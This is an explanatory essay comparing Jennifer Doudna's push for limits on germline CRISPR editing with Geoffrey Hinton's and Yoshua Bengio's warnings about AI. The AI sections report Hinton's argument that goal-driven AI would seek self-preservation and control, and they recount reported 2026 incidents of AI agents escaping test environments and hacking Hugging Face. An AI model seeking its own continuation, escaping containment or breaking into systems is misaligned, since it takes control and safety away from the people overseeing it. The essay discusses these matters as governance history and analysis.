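# Jennifer Doudna's turn to CRISPR governance and the AI pioneers' turn to safety

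## How Jennifer Doudna came to call for limits on CRISPR

Jennifer Doudna is a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2012 she and the French microbiologist Emmanuelle Charpentier turned a bacterial defence system into CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place so that researchers can change genes. They won a Nobel Prize for it in 2020. Doudna is also known for trying to limit the use of her own invention. In January 2015 she gathered a small group of scientists and legal scholars to discuss keeping CRISPR-Cas9 out of human embryos meant for birth. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists who laid the groundwork for modern artificial intelligence (AI), made a comparable turn in 2023, when they began warning publicly that AI could escape human control. Most published comparisons of gene editing and AI focus on the fields, with little about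 the people. Doudna's efforts began earlier, and enough time has passed to see how much they achieved.

### How the tool works

A bacterium that survives a virus's attack can store a short piece of the virus's DNA in its own genome. The stored pieces sit between repeated sequences, which give CRISPR its name (clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats). As Hille and Charpentier describe in *CRISPR-Cas* (2016), the cell copies each stored piece into a short strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, which guides a cutting protein such as Cas9. If the same virus returns, the RNA pairs with the matching stretch of viral DNA and the protein cuts there.

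In the summer of 2012, Doudna, Charpentier and their colleagues showed in *Science* that three parts of this system are enough to cut DNA at a chosen place: Cas9, the guide RNA, and a second RNA that activates the protein. To cut somewhere new, a researcher only has to change the guide, although *DNA-guided genome editing using structure-guided endonucleases* explains that a short fixed sequence must sit right beside the target. Older tools needed a re-engineered protein for every target, which took so much skill and labour that few laboratories adopted them.

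The 2012 experiment cut isolated DNA in test tubes. The following January, Jinek, East and colleagues (2013), working in Doudna's laboratory, reported in *RNA-programmed genome editing in human cells* that Cas9 also cuts DNA inside human cells. *Various Aspects of a Gene Editing System* explains that the cut sets off the cell's own repair machinery. The repair tends to leave mistakes, which can disable the gene. Getting the cell to insert a particular new sequence is harder than disabling a gene.

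The difference between somatic and germline editing is important to Doudna's story. Somatic editing changes DNA in a patient's body cells, so any harm is limited to that patient. Germline editing changes DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos. If a child is born, the child also carries the change in their own eggs or sperm and can pass it to later generations, who cannot consent to it.

Embryos are also difficult to edit well. Guoping Feng, an MIT biologist working with marmosets, gave MIT Technology Review figures for its March 2015 article *Engineering the Perfect Baby*. CRISPR-Cas9 disabled a gene in about 40 percent of his fertilized eggs and made a specific change to the DNA letters in about 20 percent. Only around half of the embryos would lead to live births, and many of the animals could be a patchwork of edited and unedited cells. He would need to edit about 20 embryos to get one monkey with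 the version of the gene he wanted. A breeding colony can supply that many embryos, but the same odds would be very hard to defend in a fertility clinic.

### What alarmed her

Doudna's earlier work had not raised such questions. In UCSF's *How Jennifer Doudna's Life Has Changed Discovering CRISPR 10 Years Ago* (2022), she recalls doing curiosity-driven research and teaching her classes without thinking about legal or ethical consequences.

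That changed in early 2014, when the journal Cell published the first use of CRISPR-Cas9 in primates. The team targeted three genes in one-cell embryos of cynomolgus monkeys and edited them at rates between about 27 and 60 percent, according to its later review, *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated genome editing in nonhuman primates*. A surrogate mother gave birth to twins with two of the genes disabled. *Gene editing monkeys* adds that tests of cord and placenta found no unintended edits, and that the mutations were present in germ cells, so the animals could in principle pass them on.

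In Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026), Doudna says this paper alarmed her. She could see no technical reason why human embryos should be different, and she remembers thinking, "are people really going to go there?" She was recalling this twelve years later, and such memories tend to become tidier with time. But *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg, Botchan and colleagues, 2015), the article that came out of Doudna's meeting, cites the same monkey study, along with one in mice, as the reason for concentrating on the human germline. The monkey study was therefore part of the argument by March 2015 at the latest.

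Reviewers of her memoir have been more interested in a dream. In *A Crack in Creation* (2017), which Doudna wrote with her former student Samuel Sternberg, a colleague asks her to teach somebody how gene editing works and leads her into a room where Adolf Hitler is sitting with pen and paper. He has a pig's face. He asks about "the uses and implications of this amazing technology", according to the passage reproduced on Goodreads' *A Crack in Creation Quotes*. Doudna's explanation for the pig's face is that she had been reading and thinking about attempts to humanize the pig genome. The Los Angeles Times dates the dream to 2014.

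Other accounts of the dream differ. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who came to the 2015 meeting, retells it in *The CRISPR Babies* (2025), a Science History Institute podcast episode. In his version, the visitor keeps his back to Doudna and nods along, then turns round and shows his face only when she has finished explaining. Greely's account is second-hand and the difference may mean nothing, but his version is darker because Doudna recognises Hitler only after she has taught him. The documentary *Human Nature* mentions several dreams. That need not contradict the memoir, which records more than one. *Enter CRISPR* (Zwart, 2018), a philosopher's study of the memoir, points to another about a tsunami, which Doudna would have known about from growing up in Hawaii.

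Nobody can check the dream, but the story was circulating by December 2015, when Darnovsky (2015), in *[Letter to the Editor] Genetic Control* responded to a New Yorker article that described it. That makes it fair evidence of what Doudna feared, or of how she had come to describe the fear. It is much weaker evidence of why she acted, and she herself calls it only one of the things that got her out of the laboratory. It also fits the meeting poorly. Her dream of a dictator with a notebook expresses a fear of an enemy getting hold of the tool, while the people she went on to worry about in public were respectable scientists and fertility doctors who thought they were helping families. The monkey paper explains the meeting's agenda a good deal better.

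By early 2015, MIT Technology Review had found researchers at Harvard, Northeastern University and the fertility company OvaScience working towards edited human eggs. Several people told the magazine that scientists in China had already edited human embryos. Doudna told the magazine that the capability was now "in everyone's hands" and that most of the public did not know what was coming. She hoped that if American scientists agreed to hold back, researchers elsewhere might stop too.

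Doudna describes herself as reluctant to be the one to act. In her memoir, she writes that her comfort zone ended at the rim of the petri dish and that she had never played a public role like this. But she also felt that she should act because she had been there at the beginning. She asked, "If I don't do it, who will?" in Stanford News' *AI and gene-editing pioneers to discuss ethics at Stanford*, from 2019. Her reasoning is open to the objection that others with no stake in the invention could have convened a discussion, and bioethicists had debated germline editing for decades. Doudna could, however, offer standing among the people who used the tool.

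### The Napa meeting

The one-day meeting took place on 24 January 2015 at an inn in California's Napa Valley. The Innovative Genomics Initiative, a gene-editing institute that Doudna had co-founded, hosted it.

Accounts disagree about how many people came. The Science History Institute's episode says 18, MIT Technology Review around 20, and proto.life's *What Keeps a CRISPR Creator Up at Night*, a review of the memoir, 17. The figure of 18 probably comes from the number of authors on the Science article. According to a note in that article, two of them, George Church and Martin Jinek, did not attend, and the caption to the group photograph in the Innovative Genomics Institute's *IGI Bioethics Forum Addresses Concerns About CRISPR Research* names the other 16. Most were biologists or medical researchers. Greely and Alta Charo brought expertise in law and bioethics, and Edward Penhoet came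 from an investment firm. All 16 were from the United States, and 13 worked in California, going by the affiliations in the article. Nobody on the list came to speak for patients or the general public. Zwart objects that Doudna's efforts relied on invited elite gatherings like this one and included few people from outside expert circles. That seems right for Napa, though the article itself asked for a larger, globally representative meeting to follow.

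The central question was whether treating a severe inherited disease could ever justify germline editing, if the method were safe. The article raises concerns about even what looks like the easiest case, changing a disease-causing mutation back to the sequence that healthy people usually have. Biologists knew too little about how genes interact with each other and with the environment to rule out unintended effects in later generations. There was also the old fear of a slippery slope from cures to less compelling uses. Greely had a more practical doubt, telling MIT Technology Review that clinics could already test embryos and choose a healthy one. A man with Huntington's disease could expect about half of his embryos to be free of the gene, and testing them added about $4,000 to the cost of fertility treatment.

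They also disagreed about how much to pause. Doudna wanted the pause to cover laboratory experiments on human embryos, eggs and sperm as well as clinical use, meaning edits made to start a pregnancy. "I don't feel that those experiments are appropriate to do right now," she told MIT Technology Review. Greely objected to talk of a moratorium. He argued that American regulation was already a barrier to making an edited baby, and he did not want safety used as an excuse for a ban sought for other reasons. The article discouraged clinical use but supported laboratory research, so Doudna did not get the wider pause. Greely signed the article although he saw no crisis.

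According to Zwart, participants heard during the meeting that a manuscript on editing human embryos was circulating among journals. Greely also remembers the rumour and thinks it made some of them keener to issue a statement. The rumour proved true in April 2015, when a Chinese team led by Junjiu Huang published such an experiment, using embryos that could not have developed into children.

Doudna had a model in how biologists had handled recombinant DNA, a technique for splicing DNA from one organism into another. When they developed it in the early 1970s, some of them worried about what the altered bacteria might do outside the laboratory. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who did such work himself, joined David Baltimore and others in 1974 in calling for a moratorium on the riskier experiments. The next year they brought biologists together at Asilomar, on the California coast, to agree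 on how to proceed safely. The rules that eventually followed calmed the public enough for the research to resume, and a biotechnology industry grew out of it. Berg and Baltimore, both Nobel laureates by 2015, also attended the Napa meeting.

Zwart reads Berg as Doudna's guide in the memoir, a scientist who had questioned his own invention and kept both his research and his reputation intact. The Science article concludes from the same history that public trust depends on openness. But Napa was much smaller than Asilomar, and Greely says that nobody meant its article as detailed guidelines, let alone regulation. Doudna told MIT Technology Review that germline editing should have its own Asilomar. The magazine doubted that one could succeed, because hundreds of thousands of people around the world now work in biotechnology and no single authority speaks for them.

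### How far to trust the memoir

Much of the personal side of this story comes from *A Crack in Creation*, which Doudna published when she had a good deal at stake. In February 2017, a few months before the book appeared, the US patent office had ruled against Berkeley and for the Broad Institute, where Feng Zhang had used CRISPR-Cas9 in human cells. Berkeley was appealing. *Genome editing*, Nathaniel Comfort's (2017) review for Nature, placed the book within a battle for control of the discovery story. It welcomed the anecdotes but found no "probing introspection", and complained that Doudna meets hard ethical questions with rhetorical ones. "The truth is, I don't have answers," she replied in the Los Angeles Times, a candid response that hardly addresses the complaint about introspection.

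Doudna's memoir differs from her earlier statements on at least one scientific point. *CRISPR Pioneer Doudna*, a review from the health news site STAT published by KQED, compares the two. Before the patent dispute, Doudna said in interviews that she was not sure CRISPR-Cas9 would work in animal cells. The patent office relied on those remarks when it found that the Broad's success was not an obvious next step. The memoir says there were "good reasons to expect success", which would have helped Berkeley's case. This does not prove that Doudna misremembered, but it gives readers reason to be wary of the memoir wherever credit for the invention is in question.

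The evidence for her turn to ethics is stronger, because much of it dates from the time and does not depend on the book. MIT Technology Review interviewed her around the time of the Napa meeting and recorded her alarm and her wish for a wider pause. The Science article gives the meeting's date and participants, and it discloses that she had co-founded two gene-editing companies and was an inventor on Berkeley's patents.

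Doudna's motives are harder to establish. In the Science History Institute's episode, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis recalls that some scientists developing somatic treatments wanted embryo editing stopped because they feared a public backlash against all gene editing. Doudna, a founder of two companies developing such treatments, could have had the same fear, and pressing for a pause would have served her companies' interests as well as her conscience. Doudna herself is the source for her sense that she had become Dr. Frankenstein and for the reluctance she had to overcome.

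## How Hinton and Bengio came to warn about AI, compared with Doudna

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades on neural networks, programs that consist of many simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. Hinton did fundamental work on back-propagation, a way of calculating how much each connection contributed to a mistake so that the program can adjust it. Bengio worked on attention, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input at each step. Attention led to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, with a third pioneer, Yann LeCun.

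Hinton and Bengio's field took off in the same year as Doudna's. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, where programs compete to recognise objects in photographs, and won by a wide margin. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created ImageNet, told Stanford News that industry money followed within a year or so.

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton had worked at Google since 2013, and news of his resignation broke on 1 May 2023. He told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, but Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported the regret without that qualification. In a tweet quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, Hinton explained that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the company. He rejected the New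 York Times's suggestion that he had left to criticise Google.

Hinton used to think that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". By May 2023 he thought they were very close, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views.

One of Hinton's main arguments, which he made in a talk in Cambridge that month, was that machines can share what they learn far faster than people can. Bengio summarises it in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. People pass on knowledge largely by talking, which carries about 39 bits per second. Computers can copy numbers exactly and very fast, so many copies of one neural network can study different material and then share the changes to their connections. Every copy then learns what any of them has learnt. Brains cannot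 do this, because no two are wired alike. At the speed of speech, dictating a network of a trillion connections, at 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years. A machine that learnt on the same principles as a person would therefore soon know far more than any person could.

This makes superhuman AI plausible without showing that it would be dangerous. Hinton's argument for the danger is that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to adopt two subgoals, keeping itself running and taking control, because both help it finish the job. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes a September 2026 interview in which he imagined an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would work out that people wanted the reduction for their own benefit. Hinton accepts that more intelligence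 could make people safer if the AI's main concern were their well-being, but he thinks the main concern of present systems is achieving whatever goal they have.

Android Central's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google, fears where things are headed* quotes the thought in which Hinton found some consolation, which he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Doudna gave nearly the opposite reason for speaking out, that nobody else might speak out if she didn't. Both can be right. Rivals were close behind in both fields, so an inventor who held back would probably have delayed the technology very little, but far fewer people could give warnings that carried the same weight.

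### Bengio changes his mind

Bengio has described his own turn in much more detail. In the 2023 essay he writes that he had done research since 1986 and for most of that time gave no thought to harmful uses, because AI seemed so far from human abilities. He later took up social questions, and his discussions with colleagues led to the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017–2018. He also read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the argument but carried on as before, thinking human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

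When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, though, he was impressed. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient for deliberate reasoning. But GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, reasoned visibly better, and as far as he could tell the company had mostly added computing power and training. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might close any remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research.

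Bengio found this hard, and Time reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. (He writes that the BBC's headline saying he felt "lost" was wrong and that he never said it.) He says it was hard because researchers want to believe their work does good, so they reach for reassuring arguments when somebody tells them otherwise. That may well explain how a researcher could dismiss a real danger, but it cannot show that the danger from AI is real. A scientist who has publicly repented also has a self-image to protect, and Bengio includes himself when he warns people on both sides about bias.

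Bengio has since become harsher about his earlier self. In 2023 he wrote of "somehow looking the other way". In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (October 2026), he says he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning". The 2023 account deserves more weight as history because he wrote it within months of the events and gave specific technical reasons for the change.

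In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He had outlined one approach that April in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), a talk about a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. It could monitor AI agents (systems that act on their own) and serve as a guardrail. Critics doubt that it would be ready in time, given how fast the leading companies are moving and how much they are spending. Bengio says that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work in October 2026.

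He addressed the October 2026 post to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He grants that there are real reasons to stay at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models), chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources. But he argues that safety work there is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that each company must win because its rivals would behave worse. The obvious reply is that if the most careful people leave, the least careful will make the decisions. Whether he is right depends on how often safety staff change what a company does, and he offers little evidence on that. He is also recruiting for LawZero, which he says lacks "time, and people like you".

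### What they want now

By late 2026 both men were asking for outside control over AI companies. In September, Bengio proposed licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before deploying it. Hinton also wants independent evaluators and compares AI regulation to the checks on new medicines. Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that in October they joined some 400 scientists in asking for an international body to record cases of AI escaping containment.

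Hinton is a little harder to place on speed. He told the Atlantic that regulation should be a steering wheel and not the brakes. Two months later, Kennedy (2026) put him in the "slow it down, fast" camp in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, but the phrase is hers. Hinton also wants developers to give AI a concern for people that would last even if a system rewrote its own code.

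### Doudna and Li at Stanford

Doudna had talked with the AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li well before any of this. They met at a dinner in 2019 and continued the conversation on stage at Stanford on 19 November that year. Both traced the revolutions in their fields to 2012, and neither had expected to deal with ethics. Both worried that their technologies could deepen discrimination and inequality. Doudna told Stanford News that the two fields shared these concerns, though the details differed.

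Doudna had responded by convening meetings, while Li worked on who enters the field through AI4ALL, a programme that teaches AI to students from under-represented groups and had about 500 alumni by 2019. Li explained that computer science was younger and had no ethics branch, and that she "didn't know who to talk to", according to The Stanford Daily's *Renowned scientists address ethics, ‘twin scientific revolutions’ of AI and CRISPR* (2019). Computer ethics did exist as an academic subject, so her remark probably reflects what was within an AI researcher's reach more than the state of the field. Doudna could call Paul Berg, a veteran of Asilomar, but Li had nobody comparable.

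A more diverse workforce might notice discrimination sooner. It would do less about an AI that escapes human control, but Li was not describing that problem in 2019. The conversation therefore shows how two scientists reacted to the misuse of their work, three years before Hinton and Bengio warned about a different problem.

### The three compared

Nobody appears to have compared Doudna with Hinton and Bengio person by person. The table combines what each has said and done separately.

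| | Doudna | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the 2012 breakthroughs to public alarm | About two and a half years | More than ten years | More than ten years |
| Trigger | Gene-edited monkeys, 2014 | Progress in language models, 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023 |
| Harm feared | People misusing the tool or using it too early | Misuse, and AI taking control | Misuse, concentrated power, and loss of control |
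| Commercial ties | Gene-editing companies and patents | Google, 2013–2023 | Co-founded the start-up Element AI |
| First public act | Napa meeting | Resignation and interviews | Signing the pause letter |
| Later drift | Softer on germline editing | Harder | Harder on the companies, more hopeful about a technical solution |

The AI researchers look slow compared with Doudna, but that depends largely on the starting date. Doudna held the Napa meeting about a year after the monkey paper, and Bengio signed the pause letter about four months after ChatGPT came out. CRISPR-Cas9 was cutting DNA in human cells within months of its invention, so the step to embryos was easy to foresee. The neural network of 2012 labeled photographs, which made later risks harder to foresee. But this difference does not excuse the whole delay, because Bengio had read Russell's argument by 2019 and set it aside.

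The kind of harm that Doudna, Hinton and Bengio feared matters more than when they began to warn about it. CRISPR-Cas9 does nothing until somebody uses it, so Doudna could single out one use, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and ask people not to do it. Hinton and Bengio fear misuse too, but they also think a sufficiently capable AI could cause a disaster nobody intended.

They also had different things to lose. Doudna kept her companies, which were developing treatments for patients and would lose nothing from a pause on edited babies. She says in *Why AI Hasn't Cured Anything...Yet, According to Jennifer Doudna* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg, that by June 2026 her institute had spun out 31 companies, together worth $9 billion. Hinton left Google before he spoke freely, and what he now asks for would constrain one of its most important products. He was 75, however, and a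 younger researcher would give up much more by following Bengio's advice.

By 2019 Doudna had gone from "never, ever" on germline editing to accepting that it might be justified if the technology were safe and a clear medical need could not be met in any other way. Her view of laboratory research changed even more. In 2015 she thought experiments on human embryos were inappropriate for the time being. In GZERO Media's *Gene editing tech risks and rewards*, she complains that American rules against federal funding for embryo research close off a whole line of work. The interview is undated, but it followed her 2020 Nobel Prize and mentions He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who made the first gene-edited babies, as still in prison. He was released in April 2022, so the interview probably dates from 2021 or early 2022. She still wanted strict regulation of any attempt to start a pregnancy with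 edited embryos.

Hinton has moved the other way. In March 2023, when CBS News asked him about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He has since put the chance at 10 to 20 percent over the coming decades. Bengio's shift is more mixed. He went from signing a letter to urging people to quit. But although he wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, he now says he has never been more confident that AI can remain under human control.

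Events explain part of this divergence. CRISPR treatments began to help people with sickle cell disease, while AI agents began to break out of their test environments. Doudna's long contact with patients and companies who want the technology to succeed may also have contributed to her change, although she does not say so.

### What Doudna thinks of AI

In a 2018 interview with Foreign Affairs, Doudna called AI "a great example" of a technology that advances faster than the authorities meant to control it, and put gene editing in a similar category. When she spoke to GZERO Media, she was pleased at how far scientists from different countries had agreed on standards for gene editing. She guessed that biology helped, because everybody has a body and a family, whereas people might feel "a bit more removed" from AI, which is not her field. Her explanation does not fit Bengio, who writes that his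 young grandson is constantly in his thoughts, but it may have been true of the public at the time.

Doudna's doubts about AI concern its usefulness in biology. "I'm not seeing chatbots in our own experience innovating," she told Bloomberg in June 2026. She expects AI to speed up research, provided scientists can train it on more and better data, but she does not believe that anyone can come to understand the human body by simulating it.

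The next month her own laboratory published a paper in Science that used AI to design proteins. That hardly contradicts her, since she was talking about chatbots and a protein-design program is a specialised tool. Later results are harder to reconcile with her view. In September Anthropic announced that its Claude models had helped discover an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, although CNN reported a complaint that it was essentially the same as a Copenhagen group's unpublished finding. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. AI can clearly produce new ideas in mathematics. Her point about data still has force in biology, where a computer cannot check an answer as it checks a proof and somebody usually has to run the experiment.

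### Objections to the AI warnings

Critics complain that the pioneers spoke up late and ignored people who had warned about AI before them. Timnit Gebru, for example, lost her job at Google in 2020, while Hinton worked there, in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Bengio largely agrees that he spoke up late. In the October post he wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to those who warned them earlier.

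A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. Bengio has a good answer, because he was working on discrimination and concentrated power before 2023. He also told Lovely that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one. Hinton discussed fake images and lost jobs in his early interviews, but he has less of a record on these harms. Neither complaint has much bearing on whether the warnings are correct.

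Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10 to 20 percent figure was "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, but he is right that nobody has measured this risk. Bengio concedes that there are no statistics on living with machines more capable than people. Hinton replies that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. His comparison shows why a rough estimate can be enough to justify precautions, though it is too simple. A passenger can wait for another bus, but a country that stops building AI may still face the AI that others build.

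Yann LeCun's dissent is harder to dismiss, because he shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and knows the technology as well as they do. He has long argued that language models understand too little of the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, and that new designs will be needed. Bengio once held a similar view but gave it up, and progress since then has made long timelines harder to defend. LeCun also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. That is a fair reply to science fiction, but it is weaker against Hinton's argument about subgoals, which does not assume such a desire.

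LeCun's third argument is that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft, by finding faults and fixing them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both sides could cite the incident, because OpenAI's containment had failed, but people discovered the attack and the company added safeguards, which is roughly the process LeCun describes. OpenAI later disclosed further hacks that took place after the new safeguards were in place. LeCun's method works as long as people can still make repairs, and Hinton told the Guardian that if AI "takes over, you don't get a second chance."

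## What limits the gene-editing scientists set and whether they held

Doudna and her colleagues asked for much less in March 2015 than Hinton and Bengio do now, and enough time has passed to see who complied.

### What the Napa group recommended

*A Prudent Path Forward* ends with four recommendations. The best known is to "strongly discourage" any clinical use of germline editing, even in countries whose laws might permit it, while scientific and governmental organisations discuss the implications. The paper also recommends forums where scientists and bioethicists can explain the technology and its risks. It calls for open research into how well CRISPR-Cas9 works and how often it cuts in the wrong place, including research relevant to germline therapy, and for a globally representative meeting that could recommend policies.

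The call for research is somewhat at odds with the call for restraint, because the experiments needed to judge whether embryo editing is safe also bring clinical use closer. The group accepted this, and qualified its mention of responsible uses with "if any".

The article never uses the word "moratorium". The group set no time limit on the restriction and gave nobody the job of enforcing it or deciding when to lift it. Many people still took the article for a call for a moratorium, and Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) described it that way to Guardian readers in *Human Genetic Engineering Demands more than a Moratorium*. The New York Times went further and used the word "ban" in its headline (GMWatch, *Scientists seek ban on method of editing the human genome*).

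Doudna later made this less clear when she told Kearney, in a 2020 interview in *A Viable Path Toward Responsible Use*, that she and her colleagues had "effectively called for a moratorium" but avoided the term. *Initial heritable genome editing* describes the call as "something close to a moratorium", which is about right, because the group asked scientists to hold off from clinical use for an unspecified time but did not ask them to stop anything else.

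A stricter proposal had come out in Nature a week earlier. Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and three co-authors asked scientists to agree not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells. That included embryos meant only for research, according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*. Lanphier chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, and Urnov worked for a company developing somatic treatments with an older editing tool. They thought embryo editing could have unpredictable effects on later generations. They also wrote of the fear that Baylis remembers, that a public outcry could hold back their own kind of work. That fear may explain why they included research embryos, since editing those could cause an outcry too.

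### The first edited human embryos

In April 2015 Junjiu Huang's team in Guangzhou published the rumoured experiment as *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2015). The team used embryos that fertility clinics discard because two sperm have entered the egg. They targeted HBB, a gene whose mutations cause the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and supplied a short piece of DNA for the cell to copy when it repaired the cut.

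Cas9 cut the gene in 28 of the 54 embryos the team could analyse. Only four of the 28 clearly used the supplied DNA to repair the cut. Seven copied from a similar gene nearby instead, which put unwanted changes into HBB. The edited embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells carried different versions of the gene. The team also found cuts in the wrong places, and thought it had probably missed others because it sequenced only a fraction of the genome.

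The same guide RNA had given much better results in a line of laboratory-grown human cells, so good results in cultured cells were a poor predictor of results in embryos. In the cultured cells, 14 of the 29 gene copies the team sequenced matched the supplied DNA exactly, and the team found no unintended cuts at the sites it checked.

Liang and colleagues succeeded in four of 54 embryos, which is a strong argument against clinical use, and they themselves called such use premature. The result is also an argument for allowing the research, since Lanphier and Urnov's rule would have prevented anyone from obtaining it.

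### The 2015 summit

The global meeting that the Napa group had wanted took place in Washington that December, hosted by the American, British and Chinese academies. Baltimore chaired the twelve-member organising committee, which included Doudna and Berg. Its conclusions appear in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015).

The committee said any clinical use of germline editing would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight. No proposed use met these conditions, but the committee wanted the question revisited regularly as knowledge and opinion changed.

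The committee allowed laboratory research, even on human embryos, provided that nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy. It also allowed somatic therapy, which it thought existing regulators could oversee.

The weak point was the requirement for "broad societal consensus". The committee did not explain how to measure it, whether it meant one country or the world, or who would declare that it had been reached. Readers could therefore treat the condition as a permanent ban or claim that an opinion poll had met it. Something like the latter happened in 2025, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). When the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong announced that he wanted to invest in embryo editing, he posted Pew survey results showing public support for treating serious disease in babies. A similar Pew survey of 20 countries had also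 found that majorities in 16 of them considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

In December 2015, a press report reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) predicted that scientists in most or all countries would accept the academies' moral authority. The American academies later softened their own position. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* recounts that in February 2017 one of their committees concluded that heritable editing was impermissible for now but might eventually be justified for certain medical needs, though not for enhancement.

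### He Jiankui

When the organisers of the second summit arrived in Hong Kong in late November 2018, they learned that one of their invited speakers, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had already made gene-edited babies. He had edited the CCR5 gene in the embryos of twin girls, born the month before, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The gene codes for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge write in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that they had known nothing of the experiment when they invited him.

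He Jiankui had met none of the 2015 conditions. The safety questions were unresolved, there was no consensus in favour of such an edit, and a Chinese court later found him guilty of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. His edit was also not meant to correct an inherited disease, where the case for editing is strongest.

Kearney asked Doudna about reports that several American scientists had known of He's intentions or had grown worried about them. Doudna wished someone had raised the alarm earlier, but she thought confidentiality rules had put those scientists in a complicated position. She suggested an anonymous line for reporting concerns to a body such as the World Health Organization (WHO), and a statement that nondisclosure agreements do not bind anyone in cases of severe ethical concern. If the reports are right, they are arguably more damaging to self-governance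 than He's own conduct. Someone will break any rule, but this one also depended on colleagues speaking up, and they had no obvious place to do so.

The organisers let He Jiankui speak, in the interest of openness. About 400 people attended, along with nearly 100 reporters and photographers, and more than a million watched online. Baltimore then called the experiment irresponsible and said, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community." Doudna, who was on the organising committee, told Kearney afterwards that she felt sick to her stomach.

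In its closing statement, the committee repeated that clinical use was irresponsible. Despite its anger, it also judged that the time had come to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. The field's leaders reached this view within days of learning about the worst breach so far. One reasonable defence is that detailed standards would make it harder for the next person to claim that the rules were vague. But this must have looked odd to anyone who thought it was still an open question whether to allow clinical use at all.

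### The 2019 dispute over a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in Nature for a moratorium, a word the Napa group had avoided. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) describes their proposal. Governments would publicly declare that they would not allow clinical germline editing for about five years. They would use that time to discuss the technical, medical and moral issues and work out an international framework, and each country could then choose its own rules. Laboratory research and somatic treatments were exempt.

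Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and Eric Lander, who had been on the 2015 summit committee, signed the call for a moratorium, MIT Technology Review reported. He Jiankui's experiment had persuaded them that the earlier statement was not enough. Doudna declined to sign, saying it was "a bit late" for a moratorium and that there could be better ways to prevent births from edited embryos. The disagreement did not follow the sides of the patent dispute, since Charpentier was Doudna's co-inventor and Zhang was her rival.

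Doudna explained her reasons more fully to Kearney the next year. She thought there had in effect been a moratorium since 2015 and He Jiankui had ignored it, so moratoria were "no longer strong enough countermeasures". She wanted enforceable regulation that would not stifle the technology.

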